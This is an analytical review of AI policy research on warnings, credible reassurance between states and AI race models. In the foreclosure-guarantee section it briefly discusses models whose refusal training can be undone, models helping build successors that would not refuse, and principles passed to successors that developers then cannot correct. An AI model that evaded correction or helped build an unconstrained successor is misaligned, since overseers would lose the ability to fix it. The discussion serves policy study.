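- The rival speeds up only if it thinks the chance that the laboratory is ahead is at least 50% (u = 0.5).
- If the rival speeds up, a laboratory that is ahead loses 4 (K_H) and any other loses 2 (K_L).
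- Checking the evidence and preparing a warning costs anything from 0 to 12 (C = 12), with every cost in that range equally likely.
- A laboratory that warns gains b, which includes its own benefit from a lower risk of accidents and any subsidy or good publicity.

The first case is b = 4. If the rival never reacted to warnings, every laboratory with a cost below 4 would issue one, whether or not it was ahead. Then 60% of warnings would come from laboratories that are ahead, so the rival should speed up. If the rival always reacted by speeding up, a laboratory that is ahead would gain 4 and lose 4 from a warning, so it would not issue one. Warnings would then come only from laboratories that are not ahead, and the rival would have no reason to speed up.

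In the only stable outcome where laboratories issue warnings, the rival speeds up half the time. A laboratory that is ahead then warns if its cost is below 4 − 0.5 × 4 = 2, which is true of one in six such laboratories. Any other laboratory warns if its cost is below 4 − 0.5 × 2 = 3, which is true of one in four. Each group therefore issues ten warnings, so the rival thinks there is a 50% chance that the sender is ahead and is indifferent between speeding up and waiting.

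Ding's general formula for the chance that the rival speeds up is b/b†, up to a maximum of 1, where b† = K_H + (1 − q)u(K_H − K_L)/(q − u). With these numbers b† is 8. Raising the reward from 4 to 6 has the following effects:

| For every 100 laboratories with evidence of danger | b = 4 | b = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings from laboratories that are ahead | 10 | 15 |
| Warnings from other laboratories | 10 | 15 |
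| Rival's belief that a laboratory that warns is ahead | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that the rival speeds up after a warning | 50% | 75% |
| Expected number of times a rival speeds up | 10 | 22.5 |

With the larger reward, more laboratories want to warn, especially those that are ahead. If the rival still sped up only half the time, about 55% of warnings would come from laboratories that are ahead, and the rival would want to speed up every time. It therefore speeds up more often, until enough of those laboratories stop warning that it again believes a warning has a 50% chance of coming from a laboratory that is ahead.

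An official who checked whether the subsidy was working would find more warnings, all true, from the same mix of laboratories as before, and could easily miss that the rival was speeding up more than twice as often. The belief stays at exactly 50% only because the rival in the model has a single threshold. Ding shows that if rivals differ in how much speeding up costs them, the belief rises a little with the reward, and so does the chance that they speed up.

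Compulsory publication would provoke the rival more than voluntary warnings do. If every laboratory with evidence of danger had to publish it, 60% of reports would come from laboratories that are ahead, and the rival would speed up after every report. Voluntary warnings alarm the rival less because the laboratories with the most to lose tend to keep quiet.

### Confidential warnings and the risk of accidents

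Suppose a laboratory can instead report privately to defenders, without the rival finding out. A private report reaches fewer people, so the laboratory gains 3 from it rather than 4. A laboratory that is ahead gives up 1 by reporting privately, but avoids the risk of losing 4 if the rival speeds up. If the chance that the rival sped up after a public warning were above 25%, every laboratory that is ahead would report privately, and the rival would have no reason to react to the remaining public warnings. If the chance were below 25%, none of them would report privately, and the rival would want to react every time. The chance that the rival speeds up therefore settles at 25%, half of what it was without the private channel.

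The total number of reports also rises, from 20 to about 27, and only about three of these are private. The private channel helps mostly by making public warnings less provocative. When a laboratory warns in public, the rival still thinks there is a 50% chance that the laboratory is ahead.

Whether warnings make the world safer depends on how much the defenders achieve and how much harm the rival does by hurrying. In Ding's numerical example, a warning lowers the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points, and a rival that speeds up raises it by 4. With those figures and a reward of 4, each warning lowers the risk by an average of 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1 point. With a reward of 6, the two effects cancel out, and with a higher reward, warnings raise the risk on average.

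Without outside rewards this cannot happen in the model. A laboratory's only reason to warn is then that it would suffer in an accident too. It has to pay for the warning and may lose some of its lead, so it would warn only if it expected the warning to make an accident less likely after allowing for the rival's reaction. A modest subsidy can still improve safety if laboratories have little to lose in an accident, because they would otherwise warn too rarely.

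There is some evidence that laboratories react to each other in this way. Ding cites OpenAI's statement that it began work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. The evidence that laboratories react to each other's warnings is weaker. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software, and OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". OpenAI later expanded a programme that gives defenders access to its models. But Ding notes that public records do not show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule, and Anthropic had also published information about the model's performance.

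### Do governments face the same choice?

Ding's model is about companies, so applying it to governments is an analogy, but the basic tension seems to carry over. A government that warns of a dangerous AI capability also has two audiences, and its rival can draw the same conclusion about who is ahead. A state whose rival could still overtake it has more to lose from provoking that rival. Both states also use much of the same software and would suffer many of the same accidents.

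Other assumptions look doubtful. In the model, the rival, B, can still speed up. If B is already going as fast as it can, A's warning cannot make it go faster, though it might provoke something worse. Unlike a company, which can only speed up, a government can also restrict exports, sabotage a data centre or prepare for war.

The guarantee that unrewarded warnings make accidents less likely is even weaker, because it holds only if the sender suffers from an accident no matter who causes it. A government might send a warning to protect its own citizens but care much less if B's haste endangers people elsewhere. It may also not want the danger fixed if the danger is a software flaw that it hopes to use against B.

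Confidential reporting is also harder between governments. It works in the model because the rival never learns of the report. A could warn its allies privately, but a channel for AI incidents like the one the United States and China have announced would deliver the warning to the government A is afraid of provoking. A neutral body might be able to pass on the warning without naming the country that found the danger, if B could not guess which country it was.

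### When silence should worry other states

Silence is most worrying when a government clearly has the evidence, could easily share it, and would want to if it were favorable. Suppose A has published safeguard tests for each of its last five models but publishes none for the sixth. It probably ran the tests, since it always has, and it has already shown that it can publish the results without much difficulty. Almost every state wants others to think its safeguards are reliable, so B and C would be right to suspect a problem and ask about it.

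A government that has never published anything is harder to judge. In the example where half of states have no evidence, only about 29% of silent states are hiding a poor result. If 90% of states had evidence, about 68% would be. Silence about safeguards will therefore become a worse sign as testing becomes routine. For now, incomplete records may have innocent explanations. Z.ai's silence about GLM-5.2's safeguards, for example, could mean that the results were poor or that the company had not tested them. *Silent Revision* describes how companies' safety policies can have accidental gaps because the people who list the changes record the ones they intended and overlook the rest.

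Observers can infer much less from silence about military capability, because a strong state and a weak one can both have reasons for it. Observers should rely on other evidence, such as chip purchases, instead of assuming the best or the worst. They can infer almost nothing from silence about intentions, since a government with peaceful plans has no document that would prove they are peaceful.

The absence of warnings is also no reason to feel reassured. In Ding's model with a reward of 4, 80 of every 100 laboratories with proof of danger say nothing, and 50 of those 80 are ahead. If governments behave similarly, the states that know most about the dangers of advanced AI will often keep quiet about them.

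States can learn more from another state's silence if they treat those that disclose better than those that conceal. Iraq had little reason to expect better treatment for disclosing. According to *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer 2020), continued denial kept sanctions in place, but further revelations were unlikely to lift them. If C expects to lose access to chips whether it admits to a serious AI accident or hides it, A and B cannot tell from its silence whether one has happened.

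## Making a statement of peaceful intentions believable

China's leaders have promised since the Hu Jintao era that their country's rise will be peaceful. Takei notes in *International Reputation Costs and Assurances* (2025) that other Asian countries have still grown more cautious, because China has increased its military spending and behaved more provocatively. Hu's government may have been sincere, but it had no way to prove that, and even proof would have revealed little about the intentions of his successors.

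Documents would not solve this problem. If State A gave State B the minutes of a cabinet meeting at which ministers ruled out attacking anyone, B would wonder what the ministers had said at other meetings, and the minutes would become outdated once the ministers changed their minds or lost an election. AI may make reassurances become outdated faster. *Reassurance in the Age of AI*, a commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues that governments will have to repeat reassurances more often as AI speeds up decision-making.

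Even when A threatens B, A needs B to believe that it will hold back if B complies. In an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, which RUSI quotes, "One more step and I shoot" deters only if it comes with "And if you stop, I won't". In the earlier example of preventive war, B attacked because A could not commit to sharing the prize fairly once A was stronger.

### What makes a signal hard to copy

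In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence asked how employers can recognise able workers when every applicant claims to be one. Employers can use education to identify them even if it teaches nothing useful, provided that studying is easier for able workers than for the others.

The earlier example of A opening its military data centres to B's inspectors works the same way. Suppose that B's trust is worth 30 to A, whether A is restrained or aggressive, and that inspections would do 20 worth of harm to a restrained A and 40 to an aggressive A, which has more to hide. Only a restrained A would let the inspectors in. In general, a signal separates the two types if the harm it does to the sender is smaller than the benefit of being believed for a restrained state, but larger for an aggressive one.

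Fearon applied this idea to international crises in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), where the state that wants to be believed is usually making a threat. It can sink costs by spending money it will not get back, or tie its hands by arranging to suffer later if it backs down. Leaders tie their hands when they make a threat in public. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this makes war more likely.

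A state incurs a sunk cost now, whatever it does later, but with tied hands it incurs a cost later, and only if it breaks its word. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds two more mechanisms. With instalment costs, a state commits itself now to costs it will incur later whatever it does, such as the upkeep of a foreign base. With reducible costs, it incurs a cost now but can recover it by keeping its word.

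*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies the four mechanisms to AI. The examples below come from the report, and the last column applies Spence's reasoning to them.

| Signal | AI example | Who pays, and when | Could an aggressive state copy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | A public commitment to test AI models | The government, later, in lost reputation if it breaks the commitment | Yes, if breaking it would bring a larger gain |
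| Sunk costs | Large testing facilities | Taxpayers, at the start | Yes, if it can afford them |
| Instalment costs | Continuous accounting for the use of AI chips in data centres | Data centre operators and the government, for years | Yes, unless the accounts would expose its plans |
| Reducible costs | Research on AI models that people can interpret | Developers or the government, at the start, with savings later if the models work better | Yes, because it would make the same savings |

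Methods for making threats believable are hard to adapt for reassurance. A state that builds bomb shelters makes war less damaging to itself, so its threat to fight becomes more believable. To reassure a rival, it would have to spend money on something that it recoups by staying at peace. Interpretable AI models are better evidence that a state worries about accidents than that it is peaceful, because an army planning an attack also wants AI that it understands.

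Quek tested the four mechanisms in 2017 on 1,707 American adults. They read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. They also read that the signal carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10, with 10 meaning "extremely costly". They rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 to 6.

| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
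| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Quek found that high costs made threats more believable, although the evidence was weak for costs paid in instalments. Low costs helped only when the country making the threat could recover them. Quek did not test reassurances, but if people judge them the same way, a government that spends a little on an AI testing centre to look responsible may be wasting its money.

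Politicians seem to respond to costly signals too. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon's *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* found that both sunk costs and tied hands affected how members of Israel's parliament judged another state's resolve. Quek's *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* reports earlier experiments in which determined senders sank more costs, but receivers did not back down as the senders expected. A government may therefore send a costly signal and wrongly assume that its rival has understood it.

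### What happened to some real signals

CSET looked at signals about AI in three settings. In the first, the US government promoted "democratic AI", meaning AI that respects human rights and privacy. CSET considers this a powerful message about American values, but warns that it could alienate partners who do not share those values and expose the United States to charges of hypocrisy.

The second concerned AI companies. OpenAI published a system card with GPT-4 in 2023. Researchers received it well, but Imbrie and colleagues thought it did less to convince a wider audience that OpenAI was committed to safety, because the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. They contrasted the card with Anthropic's decision to delay releasing its chatbot Claude. A delay is harder to fake than a document because the company gives up customers while it waits.

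The third setting was military AI, where states have to decide whether to reveal a capability, how to reveal it, and through which channel. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* draws that lesson from all three cases. It adds that a signal can be stronger when a government and its companies send it jointly, and warns that some signals are unintentional.

People can misread even a published policy. According to Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Pentagon officials, think tanks and world leaders often cite an American rule that autonomous weapons must have a human "in the loop". No such rule exists. The directive they have in mind requires senior officials to review some kinds of autonomous weapon. A rival that believed in the rule would be reassured by a promise the United States never made, and might feel deceived when it discovered the mistake.

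Joining an international declaration is one of the easier ways for a state to constrain itself. Yet CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that in early 2026 the United States, China, Russia and Israel all refused to sign one on the responsible military use of AI. Their refusal is weak evidence of aggressive plans, because a state that takes its promises seriously has more reason to hesitate before signing than one that doesn't.

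### Why an aggressive state will pay more to look peaceful

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines a much harder case, in which AI is about to give the United States a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could impose its will on all other states and keep that position. The paper examines whether the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use this lead to threaten their survival. If it could not, they might start a preventive war. Patell and Guest stress that such an advantage may be impossible, but rivals could fear it anyway. Their conclusions rest on formal models adapted from Fearon and Powell, and no state has yet faced the situation they describe.

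Suppose state A will soon gain an advantage over state B, and B might start a preventive war. Using invented numbers, say A would lose 10 in that war. If A is restrained, reassuring B is worth 10 to A. If A is aggressive, reassuring B is worth 50, because A avoids the war and later gains another 40 by using its advantage against B. Now suppose A tries to reassure B by spending money that it cannot get back.

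| Sunk cost | Would a restrained A pay? | Would an aggressive A pay? |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Yes | Yes |
| 11 | No | Yes |
| 51 | No | No |

No upfront cost, whatever its size, would make A's statement of peaceful intentions believable. A would bear a cost of 9 whether or not it was peaceful, so B would learn nothing from it. A cost of 11 would deter A only if it was peaceful. Paying in instalments fails for the same reason if A must pay them whatever it does.

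Sunk costs work better for threats because the state that cares most about a disputed territory also gains most when its rival backs down. With reassurance, the state that B wants to screen out gains most from being believed. Patell and Guest's model assumes, however, that a signal costs both types the same. If opening its data centres to inspection cost a restrained A less than 10 and an aggressive A more than 50, B could still tell them apart.

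A stake that A forfeits only if it attacks is more promising. If an aggressive A would gain 40 by attacking but forfeit a stake of 45, it would do better by not attacking. A restrained A would never lose the stake. Both types would therefore agree to it, so B still could not tell which one it faced, but it would no longer need to know because neither would attack.

The stake has to exceed what A could gain by breaking its promise after AI has made it far stronger. Patell and Guest call this the power-shift problem. A sum that seems enormous today might be trivial to a country whose economy AI had transformed. A's reputation may not be a large enough stake either. Other states normally punish a broken promise the next time they deal with the offender, but a state that dominated them all could ignore the punishment.

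Patell and Guest also describe a type-shift problem, where A starts out restrained but may turn aggressive later because its leaders lose office or find domination more tempting once it is within reach. Suppose B would lose 10 from war and 100 from domination by A. B does better to attack if it sees more than a 10% chance that a restrained A will turn aggressive and use its advantage. More generally, B attacks if p > c/V_B, where p is that chance, c is B's loss from war and V_B is its loss from domination.

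Patell and Guest also apply this formula to tied hands, but it is better suited to signals that reveal only what A wants now. A stake of 45 would also deter A if it became aggressive later, unless its gain from attacking had grown by then.

### Making aggression impossible, or too expensive

A could also try to remove its own ability to attack. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. A might build AI that lacks certain capabilities, such as designing new superweapons, or AI that has them but refuses to use them against another state even if A's own government asks.

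A modest step would be to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their models should behave. The United States has already pledged in the UN Charter to respect sovereignty. Patell and Guest think that even a clause A could easily get around would be some signal of peaceful intentions, and a stronger one if A had to follow a public process to change it.

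Turning the clause into a guarantee would be much harder. Developers cannot reliably make models refuse requests, and anyone with the weights can cheaply undo some of the training that makes them refuse. B would also have to be sure that A had no secret models, and the methods for verifying this are still immature. Even a model that always refused to help attack B might invent something that A's army could use in an attack, or help build a successor that would not refuse. Patell and Guest consider making a model pass its principles on to its successors, but developers might then be unable to correct a model whose principles turned out to be wrong.

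Escrow would make aggression expensive instead. A would place valuable assets with a third party and forfeit them if it used its advantage to attack. If the assets were due back on a fixed date, however, A could wait until it had them and then attack. A government might also refuse to hand over enough to deter an aggressive successor, and a state with overwhelming power might take its assets back by force.

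Patell and Guest propose solving the problem of the date by putting AI chips in escrow. State A could house many of its chips in a third country over which it had little control. It could use them remotely, so it would not need them back. If A attacked state B, the host could seize or destroy the chips. To avoid losing them, A would have to strike both countries at once. The host would need to be hard to intimidate, and few countries would be if A's lead were decisive.

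Two other ideas are even more speculative. One is a weapon that can fire only after an enemy attacks, and the other is a system that automatically disables some of A's data centres or weapons if A strikes first. Both depend on sensors that neither side can fool, since A might, for example, fake an attack on itself to unlock the weapon. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such limits on its sovereignty today, and are not sure it should.

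Patell and Guest suggest weaker steps that the United States could take sooner. The president could appoint officials with a record of restraint, the Pentagon could tell more members of Congress about secret AI weapons programmes, and new laws could require consultation with Congress before a first strike. They hope that these measures together would reassure rivals more than any one would alone. They reply to Americans who see this as a concession to adversaries that the United States would benefit from avoiding the war. They point out that during the Cold War it sometimes arranged its nuclear forces to keep relations stable rather than to win.

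### Why a rival's doubts make reassurance easier

The argument so far assumes B is certain that A will gain a decisive advantage. A real rival would probably doubt that such an advantage is possible, that A is on course to get it, and that A would use it to destroy B. Patell and Guest think this makes A's task much easier, because A only needs to keep B's fear below the level at which B would attack.

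With the costs above, B attacks if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that A will dominate it. If B were sure that A would gain the advantage, A would have to convince B that the chance of A using that advantage aggressively was below 10%. Now suppose B thinks there is a 50% chance that such an advantage is possible and, if so, a 50% chance that A will get it. The chance that A will have the advantage is then 25%, and B stays at peace as long as it thinks the chance that A would use the advantage aggressively is below 40%. If B also expects to catch up eventually, A's promise has to hold only until then.

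Unfortunately, a signal of restraint may remove some of the doubts that were keeping the peace. Suppose B starts with those beliefs and puts the chance of aggression at 35%. The overall risk is 8.75%, so B waits. A then announces strict new rules for secret AI weapons. This lowers B's estimate of the chance of aggression to 25%, but B also concludes that such weapons must be close and now thinks A is 90% likely to get the advantage if it is possible. The overall risk rises to 11.25%, so B attacks.

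Patell and Guest acknowledge this danger, which is similar to the risk that a laboratory reveals its lead by issuing a safety warning. They expect the benefits to outweigh the danger in most cases, because new rules about AI weapons would be only weak evidence that a decisive advantage was near.

### Who punishes a broken promise?

Public promises constrain a government only if somebody will punish it for breaking them. Takei tested whether a foreign public would. In May 2024, 1,515 American adults read about a massive military build-up in the 2030s, by China in some versions and by Japan in others. Some participants also read that the build-up departed from the country's earlier commitment to peace or military restraint. All participants then rated, on a scale from 1 to 4, how likely they would be to believe that country's commitments in the future.

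Telling people about the broken commitment lowered China's average rating by 0.40 points and the share of people likely to believe China by 18 percentage points. Japan's average fell from 3.07 to 2.91, and the share likely to believe Japan fell by 5 points, which was not statistically significant. Americans therefore seem to punish a rival more heavily than an ally for breaking its word.

The punishment was limited, though. Takei also asked whether people supported the country's change of policy, would work with its government, and trusted its government and citizens. Only three of the eight results, four for each country, were significant, and China fared no worse than Japan. Americans who knew about the broken promise were not significantly less willing to work with either government. The experiment measured the damage after a promise was broken. It did not test whether the prospect of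 such damage makes a promise more believable, and its scenario was not about AI.

Voters at home may be more forgiving than foreigners. Takei cites two experiments in which people punished a leader for breaking a promise of peace, but an attempt to replicate one of them failed. A 2025 Gallup poll of 3,128 American adults suggests one reason voters might excuse a broken promise about AI. Their support for building AI-enabled weapons rose to 53% if another country was believed to be developing them, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). Gallup found that 32% were opposed in that scenario.

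A president might find a narrower promise harder to break. In a poll of 1,976 American adults published by ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, 79% said that a human should always make the final decision to use lethal force, and Democrats and Republicans agreed equally. But neither poll covered broken promises or how officials in a rival state would interpret an American promise.

### Can research make harmlessness easier to show?

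In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, AI policy researcher Brundage argues that how to make peaceful intentions believable deserves urgent research because, without good evidence that others are being careful, companies and armies will cut corners on safety for fear of falling behind. He wants outsiders to be able to trust what a developer or military says about its AI's risks and uses, and to be confident that it will not cause a catastrophe by accident or let thieves steal its AI and cause one.

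Other states should also be confident that state A has no current plans to harm others, and that they would see any change of plan in time to respond. This last condition offers a way around the type-shift problem, which is that a peaceful state may not stay peaceful. A cannot prove that it always will, but it might be able to make sure that state B would notice if it changed.

Brundage reasons mainly by analogy with arms control. Rival states have inspected each other's nuclear facilities, and inspectors visit chemical factories without revealing the factories' trade secrets. The United States and the Soviet Union ran a Joint Verification Experiment to find out whether monitoring underground nuclear explosions would work. For AI, Brundage proposes starting with trials at companies, and thinks militaries might eventually test one another's systems. Governments would also have to keep track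 of computing power, because showing a rival one harmless project will not reassure it if a state could be hiding a dangerous one.

The proposal most relevant to intentions is a worldwide system of rewards for whistleblowers who expose false claims about AI. An employee may know about a plan that no satellite or sensor could detect. But Brundage warns that rewards could encourage false reports and leaks of dangerous technology, and that whistleblowers in military projects might be in great danger.

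Even if the research succeeds, some governments may not use the results. They may want their rivals to fear them, or want to stay free to change their plans. Brundage's definition of harmlessness also excludes economic harm. State A could convince state B that it would never attack and still give B good reason to fear for its own industries.

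## Whether knowing a rival's progress slows an AI race or speeds it up

Two states that do not fear attack may still race each other to build more powerful AI. If each fears that the other will finish first, they may skimp on safety and cause an accident that harms both. Researchers have built several models of such races, and the results seem to conflict on whether the racers would be safer if they could see each other's progress.

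*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gave an early and pessimistic answer. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winning team's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster. Enmity measures how much teams mind losing, from 0, where they do not care who builds the AI, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

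The table applies the paper's formulas to two teams. Each team knows only its own capability when information is private, and both teams' capabilities when it is public.

| Enmity | Maximum capability (μ) | Risk with no information | Risk with private information | Risk with public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.9 | 1.44 | 20% | 49% | 49% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

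Ignorance is safest in every row, because a team that does not know even its own capability cannot tell when cutting corners would win it the race. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to this state in 2013, when nobody knew how hard powerful AI would be to build.

Whether private or public information is safer depends on the case. With private information, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team wins only if its rival is also weak. With public information, a strong team also takes risks if its rival is close behind. Public information is therefore more dangerous in the first row, where enmity is high and capability matters much more than cutting corners. It is safer in the last row, because a team has less reason to take risks when it can see that it is behind and doesn't much mind losing.

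### When a small lead may not be enough

In that model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. Two states race to build a dangerous military technology, such as a powerful AI system, in the following steps:

1. Chance gives each state a capability, x, between 0 and μ.
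2. Each state chooses its safety, s, between 0 and 1.
3. Its performance in the race is k = x − s.
4. State i beats state j with probability e^(mk_i) / (e^(mk_i) + e^(mk_j)), where m is the decisiveness of the race.
5. The winner uses the technology. It works with probability s, and otherwise there is a disaster.
6. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 minus enmity to the loser. A disaster is worth 0 to both.

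Decisiveness (m) is how likely a small lead is to win the race. A state whose performance is 0.1 better than its rival's has a 52% chance of winning if m is 1, 65% if m is 6 and 99% if m is 50.

The effect of public information is easiest to see when decisiveness is unlimited, so that the better performer always wins. The leader's safety then equals the capability gap divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity is 0.9 and A leads B by 0.09, A chooses a safety of 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster, and B chooses 0.01.

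A cannot choose a safety above 0.1 without giving B a reason to overtake. If A chose 0.2, B could win with a safety just under 0.11, which would be worth about 0.11 to B, while letting A win would be worth only 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. When A's safety is 0.1, B gets 0.01 whether it wins or loses, so it gains nothing by overtaking. With a wider gap of 0.45, A could raise its safety to 0.5, and with a gap of 0.9 or more it could take no risk at all. The race therefore becomes safer when the two states learn that they are far apart, and much more dangerous when they learn that they are close.

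Which effect is larger depends on decisiveness (m). In a case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with an enmity of 0.9 and a μ of 1.44, public information is safer than private information when m is below about 6 and riskier when m is above it. When decisiveness is lower, luck matters more and states gain less by cutting corners. States that know they are nearly tied respond to this more quickly than states that know only their own capability, because small differences in performance matter most to them.

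However, secrecy has little advantage at the other extreme. In the second row of the table above, which is the same case with unlimited decisiveness, the two risks differ by less than 0.01 percentage points. Secrecy would have a clear advantage if μ were larger, as in the first row.

The model also covers races in which the loser can cause a disaster, for example by testing its own version of the technology. This raises the risk whatever the states know, because each state's own care does less to prevent a disaster, so each takes less care, and because the loser is usually the weaker and more reckless of the two. AI probably fits this kind of race better, since several companies had accidents while testing their AI models in the summer of 2026.

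It is hard to say how decisive an AI race would be. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to rise as research becomes more predictable, and illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the United States could forecast fairly accurately when it would have a bomb, and it continued its work in secret. In 2023 Emery-Xu and colleagues warned against AI hype, because experts then thought human-level AI was decades away. If governments now believe that human-level AI is near and that the way to build it is clear, then under the same model they have a reason to keep their capabilities private.

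### How well four historical races fit

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with one race for each combination of information and gap.

| Race | Information | Gap with a capable leader | Risk taken by the laggard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental missiles | Private | Large | High |
| Space race | Public | Small | High |
| South African bomb | Private | Small | Low |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Public | Large | Low |

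In October 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and would have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959, so the United States hurried to catch up. In 1961 the United States, which had 40 missiles, learned that the Soviet Union had only 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that the Soviet Union might have prevented the race by credibly sharing its true capabilities.

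The model fits the first part of this story well, since a state that thought it was behind took more risk. It does not fit the second part, because the United States built nearly all of the more than 1,000 missiles it had by 1965 after learning that it was ahead. The model also describes a different kind of race, in which states compete to be first with a new technology rather than to build more missiles.

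The space race is a better example of openness speeding things up. Before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, President Eisenhower had given low priority to the speed of the American satellite programme. He raised that priority after the launch, and the first American satellite was in orbit four months later. But the case lacks a disaster that would hurt both sides. The failed American satellite test that December did no harm to the Soviet Union, and Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that this race was probably less risky than many others.

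South Africa worked on nuclear weapons in secret from 1971, assembled its first in 1979 and had built five more by 1990. Its secrecy did not provoke rivals into building their own bombs, and the response from abroad was moderate. But it is unclear whom South Africa was racing. The hostile powers that Emery-Xu and colleagues mention are the United States and the Soviet Union, which were both far ahead. South Africa seems to have kept its program secret to avoid punishment rather than to hide its progress from a close competitor. The program was not completely secret either, since American suspicions led to an embargo on nuclear fuel.

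The Non-Proliferation Treaty fits the model least well. Most states know that they are far behind the nuclear powers and do not try to catch up, as the model predicts. But they also receive civilian nuclear technology under the treaty and would risk retaliation if they built a bomb. Either of these could explain their restraint on its own.

The four cases were chosen to fit the theory's four categories, so they can illustrate the theory but cannot test it. They do give some reason to doubt that good news about a rival slows a race. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. But Emery-Xu and colleagues note that the American project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war. In both the bomb and missile races, good news about the rival came when the programme was already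 well under way, and did not stop it.

A large gap may not calm a race in theory either. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), a draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models a race in which states can wait and learn, and the laggard may catch up. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, an earlier version found that a larger gap makes the race more dangerous if enmity is high.

### Watching and responding

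In the models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu, each side chooses its level of safety once and can't respond to what the other does, as real competitors can. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of people played a race lasting at least five rounds. In each round, a player moved one step by choosing safe development or one and a half steps by choosing unsafe development. Unsafe choices also brought a larger immediate reward but raised the player's own risk of a setback.

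The researchers had expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no difference. The opponent's previous choice mattered more. In the fullest statistical models of the 338 players' choices, an unsafe choice by the opponent nearly doubled the odds that a player would choose unsafely in the next round. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks.

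These patterns come from an analysis that the researchers had not planned in advance. All players could see their opponent's moves, so the experiment cannot show what secrecy would have changed. A setback also hurt only the player who suffered it. Still, the experiment suggests that people who can watch a rival will copy both its caution and its recklessness.

Copying is useful if both sides would rather be cautious. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either race towards superintelligence or pause. Racing is assumed to carry a 15% risk of catastrophe, and, unlike in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a catastrophe can be far worse than losing. The states race if they think a catastrophe would do little harm, especially when they are nearly level, and both pause if they think the harm would be very great. In between there can be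 a region that the paper calls "Trust", where each state would pause if it were sure the other would too.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but said that it was very hard to have an enforceable agreement.

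### Pacing instead of racing

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), the same two economists ask when firms would hold back without one. In their model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Safety research advances at a fixed speed, g, which is slower than racing. There is no danger until the more advanced firm's AI gets ahead of safety research. After that, a disaster may strike at any time and end both firms' profits for good.

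Firms that race both develop at full speed forever. If they pace each other instead, they advance together at the speed of safety research while they are level. If one falls behind, it races until it catches up, and the leader may wait for it.

A firm's progress raises its own profits at a rate α and lowers its rival's at a rate β. The firms' behavior depends on how the danger compares with two cutoffs, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. In one of the paper's examples, α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

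| Danger | Stable behaviour | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing | Both firms earn more by racing, even after allowing for the risk |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | Racing or pacing | Each firm holds back if the other does, and races if the other races |
| Above 1 | Pacing | A firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does |

In the middle region, which resembles the "Trust" region of Roussel and colleagues, both firms would be better off if both paced, but neither can bring that about alone. In the paper's example, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced.

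Faster safety research makes pacing easier, because firms give up less growth by waiting for it. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.9, the cutoffs would fall to 0.1 and 0.2.

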